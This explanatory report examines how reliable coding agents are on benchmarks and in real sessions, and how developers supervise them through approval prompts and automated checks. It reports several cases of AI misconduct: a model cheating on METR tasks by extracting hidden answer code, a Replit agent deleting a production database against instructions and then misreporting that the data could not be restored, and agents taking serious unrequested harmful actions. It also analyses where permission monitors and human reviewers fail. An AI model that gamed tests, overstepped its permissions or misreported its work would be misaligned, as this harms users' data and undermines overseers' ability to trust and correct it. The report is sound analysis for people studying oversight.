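Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The model scored 49.1 per cent on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9 per cent on another, FrontierSWE v2, where GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 per cent, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The figures come from Anthropic's own comparison, in which models ran at different effort settings. At its highest effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per FrontierCode task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

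The share of Fable's patches that cleared every blocker is probably higher than its score of 49.1 per cent, and can't be lower, because a patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100. If the patches that cleared the blockers earned 80 per cent of the available marks on average, for example, about 61 per cent of all patches would have cleared them. The score therefore isn't the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The maintainers also chose difficult tasks, so an agent may do better on a developer's ordinary work.

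Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for models to memorise the answers but also prevents outsiders from auditing the tests the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

The late-2026 results are a better guide to the best agents than FrontierCode's June scores, and METR's merge rates are too old to describe current models. Early SWE-bench Verified scores, such as the 40 to 52 per cent that METR gives for the best models of early 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' judgments remains more relevant, because it concerns how people measure success as well as the models. Only another review by maintainers could show whether the gap between test results and their judgments has shrunk.

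### Success in everyday sessions

Benchmarks give an agent one attempt at a task someone else has written. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined everyday use in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, so users could correct the agent or change their request.

Anthropic used a model to classify each transcript by whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. To count as a verified success, a session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic did not survey the users and couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards. It also used a model to rate how much expertise the user showed in the task.

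Users rated intermediate or above reached verified success in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions and at least partial success in 91 to 92 per cent. For novices, the figures were 15 and 77 per cent. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind and value of work, subject, month and broad occupation, and it excludes sessions without a clear goal. Working in software made less difference. Users who worked in software reached verified success in about 30 per cent of all sessions, against 26 per cent for everyone else.

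Sessions outside the 28 to 33 per cent with verified success did not necessarily fail. Only 56 per cent of all sessions were mainly about writing, fixing or testing code or managing other agents. Someone who asks how a program works may get a perfect explanation without running a test or saving a change, and many satisfied users leave without saying so. The 91 to 92 per cent figure overstates how often the work was correct, because it includes sessions that achieved only part of what the user wanted. Even the verified figure may be too high, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed their tests.

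Part of the link between expertise and verified success may come from how expertise was measured. The model judged it partly by what users asked Claude to check. A user who asks for tests will look more expert and is also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as hard evidence of success. This can't easily explain why novices also reached partial success less often, since that required no such evidence. Novices also abandoned 19 per cent of the sessions that ran into trouble without producing any code, against 5 to 7 per cent for other users. Skilled users probably get better results from the same agent, so its reliability depends partly on who is using it.

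### How the figures can all be right

The table shows the main results by who judged the work and whether a person could help the agent while it worked. The first two rows are averages over the five models METR tested, calculated from its published figures without the allowance for human patches.

| Measure | Who or what judged the work | Help from a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified problems in METR's sample | Hidden tests | No | About 56% |
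| The same problems, as judged by maintainers | Hidden tests, then maintainers | No | About 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 | Tests and maintainers' criteria | No | Score of 49.1% |
| Claude Code sessions, verified success | A model, plus hard evidence | Yes | 28–33% |
| Claude Code sessions, at least partial success | A model | Yes | 91–92% |

The same piece of work could count as both a success and a failure. Suppose an agent fixes the online shop's discount-code bug by copying 40 lines from another file. The tests pass, so a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would record a success. A maintainer would ask for the duplicate code to be removed, so METR would record a failure. If the developer then tells the agent to reuse the existing code and saves the result, Anthropic's method would probably record a verified success. If she instead closes the session after the first patch without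 commenting, the same method might record only a partial success.

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Developers who plan to merge patches unread need to know how often the first version is fit to merge, while those who correct the agent as they work with it care more about how often they finish the job together and how long that takes. Nearly half of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2026 trusted AI output when it was easy to verify. If they do verify it, a low first-attempt merge rate would not show that they were wrong to trust it.

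### The same task, five times

These figures are averages, so they don't show whether an agent keeps failing on the same tasks. Two measures that do are pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. The agent's overall result on each measure is the average across tasks.

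The table compares three imaginary agents that each succeed in 90 per cent of attempts.

| How the agent behaves on ten tasks | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every attempt at every task | 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| Always solves eight and solves the other two half the time | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| Always solves nine and never solves the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

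If an agent does a task correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of doing the task correctly five times in a row (0.9⁵). A developer who sees five successes may conclude that she can stop checking, but she would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. No task is safe to leave unchecked, so a job that runs every night needs a check every night.

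If the agent always fails the same one of ten tasks, the developer can do that task herself and leave the other nine unchecked. But it is hard to recognise that task in advance, especially when her next request resembles several earlier ones without matching any of them. Comparing two of the agent's attempts at a task may not reveal that it is the one the agent fails, because both attempts may contain the same mistake.

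Pass^5 measures the chance of completing the same task five times, not five different tasks. If a developer draws five new tasks at random from a large pool, each of the three agents has about a 59 per cent chance of completing them all. A more consistent agent improves her odds only if she can use what she learned from earlier tasks to choose later ones.

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. Suppose a developer has an agent write five patches and keeps one that passes the tests. If the tests are sound, the first agent in the table will almost always give her a working patch. But if the tests miss the faults that METR's maintainers found, she may keep a bad patch and discard a good one.

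Real agents probably fall somewhere between the extremes. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, o3 attempted each problem 64 times. If the 138 problems that OpenAI reviewed were all the ones that o3 did not solve consistently, it solved the other 362 consistently. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, an agent would solve only about one problem in 850 all 64 times. OpenAI doesn't define "consistently", and o3 is an old model, but its failures seem to have been concentrated on particular problems. Some of that concentration came from flawed tests, which would reject the same correct solution every time.

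## Where do coding agents go wrong?

If an agent keeps failing on the same tasks, a developer can avoid some of the failures by learning what those tasks have in common. The best-measured clue is length, with agents failing more often on tasks that would take a person longer. But a developer can't tell from a task's length what kind of mistake to expect or whether anyone would notice it. Code that won't compile is obvious within seconds, while a security hole in an online shop's checkout can go unnoticed for years.

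### Success falls as tasks get longer

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that METR expects the agent to complete half the time. That human time is a measure of the tasks' difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

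*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of *t* at which *P* is 0.8, which works out as *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

The table shows the newest models that have both horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces this file. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

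| Model and release | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio of 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 49 min (21–105 min) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 66 min (32–132 min) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 70 min (27–170 min) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 90 min (52–159 min) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 54 min (24–109 min) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 6.3 |
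| Claude Mythos Preview (early), Apr 2026 | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 5.6 |

A developer might give Opus 4.6 a long day's work because its horizon is 12 hours, but she should expect it to fail about half of such tasks. For an 80 per cent success rate, the tasks would have to be around 70 minutes long. Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon is about half as long as Opus 4.6's at a 50 per cent success rate, but longer at 80 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that this could be chance, but it shows why the 50 per cent horizon may not identify the better agent for work that nobody will check.

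METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview would put its 99 per cent horizon at about three and a half minutes, but this estimate is very rough because the curve fits short tasks badly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is for an AI. It found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. Cutting a half-hour job into five-minute pieces may therefore do little to make each piece more reliable.

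Splitting a long job into smaller pieces can make an agent less likely to finish it. By METR's curve, Mythos Preview has about a 73 per cent chance of completing a five-hour task and a 95 per cent chance of completing a half-hour one. If failures are independent, it would have only a 57 per cent chance of completing ten half-hour pieces in a row. Splitting the job helps if the developer checks each piece before the agent builds on it.

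A task's length is also a weak guide to whether an agent will complete it. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 probably had only six attempts at each task, so an imperfect agent could succeed every time by luck. Even so, its results varied widely across tasks of similar length.

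Agents may go wrong more often when the work is messy. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and agents did worse on the messier ones. The age of the code may matter too. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that agents bring real gains on new code and smaller or negative ones on mature projects. They found no study designed to test this.

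The human times are also uncertain. METR's professionals were new to the code, so someone who knows a project well would probably finish sooner. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that an error as large as the differences between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of his analysis. The horizons are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether an agent can handle a particular 70-minute job.

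The tests behind the table have too few long tasks to measure newer models reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's updated measurements, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50 per cent horizon and the usual ratio between the two horizons still holds, the 80 per cent horizon would be between four hours and a little over nine.

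### Wrong behaviour, breakage and misread intent

The time horizon counts all failures the same way. Some of the test-passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected did not fix the reported bug, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. It is especially hard to measure how often agents break other code. An agent's score on SWE-bench Verified combines this breakage with failure to fix the bug. A project with few tests would also record less breakage than one with many, even if agents did equal damage to both.

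An agent can also pass tests by cheating, which makes a passing test weaker evidence that its code works. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It also said that the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in everyday work may be lower or higher.

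An agent can also misread a request and do competent work on the wrong problem. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved, but it still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. METR doesn't report how often this happened, and a rate from 38 unusually hard tasks would be weak evidence about ordinary requests.

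Suppose the online shop's developer asks for a discount code that works once per customer, but the agent limits it to once per order. The agent then writes a test for one use per order, which passes. The test is based on the same misunderstanding as the code, so rerunning it would not reveal the mistake.

### Security flaws

Veracode, which sells software security testing, has tested more than 100 models since 2023. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), it gave 11 new models 80 programming tasks covering four languages and four kinds of vulnerability. Each task can be completed in a secure or an insecure way, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). GPT-5.5 did best, choosing the secure option in 68 per cent of tasks, and six of the 11 scored between 50 and 53 per cent. The average for all the models Veracode has tested is 56 per cent.

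Veracode's 44 per cent figure can't be applied to all AI-written changes, because Veracode selected tasks in which a programmer could easily introduce a vulnerability. Many ordinary changes, such as moving a button, offer no such opportunity. Veracode also tested models rather than agents in a working project, where an agent might run a security scanner and fix what it finds. The rates alone don't show whether human programmers would do better on the same tasks.

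Results also varied widely from the average by type of flaw. In the 2025 tests, according to *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, models avoided weak cryptography in 85.6 per cent of tasks and SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, in 80.4 per cent. They avoided cross-site scripting in only 13.5 per cent and log injection in 12 per cent. Cross-site scripting happens when a web page displays a user's text without disabling any code hidden in it, so the code runs in another visitor's browser.

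The difference probably has to do with how much context each task needs. A model can choose a strong encryption method from one line of code, but to prevent cross-site scripting it has to identify text that came from a stranger and will end up on a page. For a developer with limited time, these figures are more useful than the average because they suggest first checking the places where the program displays or logs what users have typed.

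### Code that is harder to maintain

Code can work and be secure but still make later changes harder. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied 518 open-source projects before and after their first agent-written pull request, and compared them with similar projects that had not adopted agents. Most of the 518 adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025. The researchers measured quality with Sonar's SonarQube, which flags suspicious code and scores cognitive complexity, or how hard the branches and loops are to follow.

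In the 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, warnings rose by 18 per cent and complexity by 35 per cent. In the other 117, which already used editors with AI built in, warnings rose by 19 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and complexity by 43 per cent. The amount of duplicated code did not change significantly in either group.

The rise in complexity doesn't seem to be just a result of projects getting bigger. The first group added 77 per cent more lines than expected, but the analysis adjusted for project size, and complexity also rose in the second group, which showed no significant change in lines added. However, complexity in the second group was already elevated two months before the first agent-written pull request, so agents can't have caused all of it. The researchers also acknowledge that the matched projects may have differed from the start. Agents probably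 made these projects more complex, but the 35 and 43 per cent figures are uncertain estimates of how much.

### What would reveal the fault?

How much trouble a fault causes depends heavily on how soon someone finds it. The table sorts example faults from the online shop by the earliest check that would normally reveal them.

| Check | Example | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The new code calls a function that doesn't exist | Wrong behaviour |
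| Test | The discount fix stops gift vouchers from working | Breakage elsewhere |
| Reader or code scanner | The page displays a customer's name without disabling code in it | Security flaw |
| Reader | The agent copies 40 lines instead of reusing them | Poor maintainability |
| Reader who knows the request | The code works once per order instead of once per customer | Misread intent |
| Production use | Two customers redeem the last discount at the same moment | Wrong behaviour |

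When a fault is found depends partly on the project. In a language such as Python, a call to a missing function may go unnoticed until that line runs. If nobody has written a test for gift vouchers, customers may be the first to find that they don't work. Michels and colleagues define vibe coding as describing what a program should do and then judging the result by running it instead of reading it. People who work this way may leave their users to find faults that reading the code could have caught.

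Agents run compilers and tests themselves, so a larger share of the faults that reach developers can be found only by reading the code. Suppose an agent's first draft has 100 faults, of which compilers or tests could find 60 and only a reader could find the other 40. If the agent fixes 54 of the 60, the finished code has 46 faults, and 40 of them still need a reader. The agent has become more reliable, but the reader has just as many faults to find, and a developer who sees fewer failed tests may conclude that she can read less.

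### A deleted database

Some harm comes from commands that an agent runs while it works, and never appears in a diff. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from production ones.

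Even a collection of incidents can't show how often agents do this, because people publicise disasters and not uneventful sessions. Michels and colleagues stopped adding deployment failures to their review once they had established a pattern, and they say these cases show that such failures occur but not how often.

A developer's own experience is little help in judging rare failures either. If an agent deleted a database in one session out of 10,000, she would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no deletions in 500 sessions. If each deletion cost £50,000, the average cost would be £5 a session. A bug that appeared in every tenth session and took £20 of her time to fix would cost an average of only £2. Lemkin's case suggests that reading code more carefully would not have helped, but that denying the agent access to the production database would have.

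### Which faults have declined?

Newer models have improved most on work that a computer can check. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports that AI-written code now compiles almost every time. Models also fail less often on long tasks. In the five months between Opus 4.5 and the early Mythos Preview, the 80 per cent horizon of Anthropic's models, the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time, rose from 49 minutes to 3.1 hours. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. But the 50 per cent horizon, the headline figure, has grown about as fast as the 80 per cent one, so developers who rely on it will still overestimate how much work they can safely hand over.

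The security of AI-generated code has barely improved. The average pass rate in Veracode's security tests was 55 per cent in 2025 and 56 per cent in 2026. That average appears to include every model since the tests began, so the 11 new models could hardly have moved it. But six of the 11 scored no more than 53 per cent and none scored above 68, so their own average was at most 60. The pass rate for cross-site scripting was 15 per cent, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), against 13.5 the year before. Up to 2025, models had been getting better at avoiding SQL injection and weak cryptography. The 2026 results date from July, so they don't cover models released since.

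It is unclear whether agents' code has become easier to maintain. METR's maintainers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than earlier Claude models, but the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied mostly adopted agents before that model's release in September 2025. There is no reliable starting rate for measuring changes in how often agents break code elsewhere or take destructive actions.

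Judgement remains a weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Neither exercise was ordinary programming, and the results don't show whether earlier models were worse. Newsroom America gives a reason to expect slower progress on judgement. It reports that AI developers can train models by trial and error when a computer can mark the answer, but that this is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

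## How much freedom do developers give agents, and do they read what they approve?

An agent can delete a production database only if someone has given it access. Developers limit what an agent does by choosing in its settings which actions need approval, and then by approving or rejecting those actions. Usage records capture both better than surveys can. But most of the available records belong to Anthropic, which sells one of the agents and benefits if people conclude that agents need less supervision.

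### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission at each step, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

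Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have approved every action only because they had not yet changed the setting. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted a more independent agent from the start. The rise from 20 to 40 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical user's trust grows.

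Other settings also reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A rule that allows every Python command lets an agent do almost anything a Python program can, including deleting files. Between about 24 and 48 per cent of active users had a rule at least this broad, depending on whether Anthropic's percentages refer to people with rules or to all active users.

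OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users at the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another Codex session with its restrictions off.

The early figures for auto-approve no longer match most users' experience. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, so a developer who sees few approval prompts may have kept the default.

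### Does interrupting mean watching?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by actively monitoring it instead of approving each action. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions could have risen even if nobody watched more closely. A developer who has turned off approval prompts can't stop a bad command by refusing it, so she has to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that Claude takes longer chains of actions for expert users, which gives them more to interrupt.

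Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a developer could notice without following the work closely. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns.

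An interruption rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show whether people act at the right times. To find out, Anthropic would have to count the turns that went wrong without an interruption.

Independent logs show a different pattern of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5 per cent of turns. That rate stayed stable over the eight months of data, even though the share of all sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20 to over 50 per cent. If developers had made up for the extra freedom by monitoring more actively, they would probably have interrupted more often. However, the paper tracks the rate by date rather than by each user's experience, and many of these early adopters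 may already have been experienced.

The same developers pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They were about ten times as likely to object after the agent had stopped as to interrupt it. They may not have read the code first, since someone can report a failure after just running the program. Objecting afterwards works for a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but is too late for a command that has already deleted customer records.

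*From Delegation to Action Approval*, the academic survey of 203 agent users from August and September 2026, asked developers when they intervene. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 57 per cent watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their reasons were mostly about the task:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
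| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

Dangerous commands may be lower on the list only because they are rarer. Still, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and the survey found no sign that they used more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Experienced users probably monitor agents, as Anthropic says, but they seem to do it mainly to keep the work on course. When a harmful step takes less than a second, interrupting the agent is a poor substitute for a permission prompt.

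### Could agents handle more freedom than they get?

Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is the length of the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose smoothly from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If capability alone determined how long agents worked, Anthropic would expect a jump at each model release. It therefore infers that existing models could have worked for longer than users had been letting them.

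The smooth rise suggests that something besides new models contributed. That could be growing trust, but Anthropic also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible causes. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work from the holidays. Because the measure changes with the mix of users, it is an uncertain guide to how much freedom any one user allows. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout, so we can learn little about ordinary use from the longest turns.

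Anthropic also compares turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours. The company warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the mismatch is large enough to undermine the comparison. The five hours is how long people take, so an agent that worked six times as fast would finish in about 50 minutes, close to the longest turns in Claude Code. A 50 per cent success rate is also a generous standard for what a model can "handle". At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's estimate drops to tasks that take people less than an hour.

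Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So this group intervened less without getting worse results. But better models could explain both changes, and the staff know the product unusually well.

An agent's freedom depends on what it can access as well as how long it works. An agent with a production password can do more harm in ten seconds than one that spends an hour rewriting a copy of a project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80, the user had let the agent act without approval. Such reports can't show how often auto-approval leads to harm, but these users had evidently given their agents too much freedom. Others may give too little, for instance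 by approving every harmless test run by hand.

Agents do not seem to get less freedom on harder tasks either. On Anthropic's public API, which businesses use to build their own agents for coding and other work, people were involved in at most 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. That may be a good reason to supervise complex work differently, but it does not make unsupervised work any safer.

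In the survey of 203 developers, how much freedom agents had depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers to rate how independently their agents worked on 11 activities. About 53 per cent gave high ratings for testing and 34 per cent for planning. Differences between developers' average ratings accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation, and differences between activities' average ratings for 2.1 per cent. The remaining 70 per cent includes measurement error, but also cases where one developer gives an agent more freedom with tests and another gives it more with documentation. Individual developers may therefore still give agents more freedom on some tasks than on others, but differ on which tasks those are.

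### Why approving 97 per cent of prompts proves little

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company took this as a sign that many people click through reflexively. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

Neither figure can show whether people read the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, more than Claude Code's users do. The table shows how four reviewers would handle 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous.

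| Reviewer | Safe prompts refused | Dangerous prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only dangerous commands | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Catches every danger but also refuses 290 safe commands | 290 | 10 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random without reading | About 300 | Probably none | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third reviewers approve at the same rate, but one catches every danger and the other catches almost none. The best reviewer's approval rate is closer to that of someone who approves everything than to the rate those two share.

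Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues describe an example from OpenAI's internal use in which Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the area where Codex could work freely. The other 720 went to a second agent for review, which approved 713, or 99 per cent.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The same people can hardly be approving everything out of habit, so the format probably matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while plans, another format for review, give more information. A short command can hide what it will do. In an example from the study of mishandled files, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine but authorises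 whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the study's 290 reports.

The 39 per cent figure shows that many users consider plans before accepting them, but not whether they would notice a dangerous step. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design or wants to add something.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

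Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The automated check behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. If testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, they would have stopped only 6 more commands, for a total of 943.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would exaggerate the decline unless Anthropic chose at random when the command appeared. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it did.

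Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3 per cent of them, the share of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, then they were almost six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. A developer at that later stage would offer little more protection than one who refused prompts at random.

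The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, because the code was not theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82 per cent of practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers would therefore probably refuse a larger share of dangerous commands at work than the testers' 13.6 per cent, though nobody has measured how much larger.

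People did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had them supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who judged every action through ordinary prompts approved 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. They had far fewer decisions to make, supervising was their whole task, and they met overreaching actions often enough to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to real use. People can evidently recognise many bad actions when they are looking for them, but a developer who has seen 200 harmless commands in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one.

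Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and it designed both the comparison and the automated check. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so wide that the check would probably have outperformed even considerably more careful testers, but only on commands like these. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which report outside tests on ambiguous requests, found much higher miss rates for automated checks.

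Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment supports only the claim that the automated check is better than clicking "approve" without paying attention, which it often replaces.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. A model rated the harm and how clearly the user had asked for the action.

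These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode let agents take more actions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of auto-mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse.

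Users had also chosen their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where mistakes do more harm. Others may have used auto mode mostly for work they considered safe. The comparison shows that manual approval fails to prevent some serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence that switching to auto mode would reduce that harm.

### Fatigue or earned trust?

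Developers who approve prompts without reading them may have learned that the agent's commands are usually safe. They may also be tired or in a hurry. Anthropic calls the decline in attention "approval fatigue", but its usage data can't distinguish fatigue from the other explanations.

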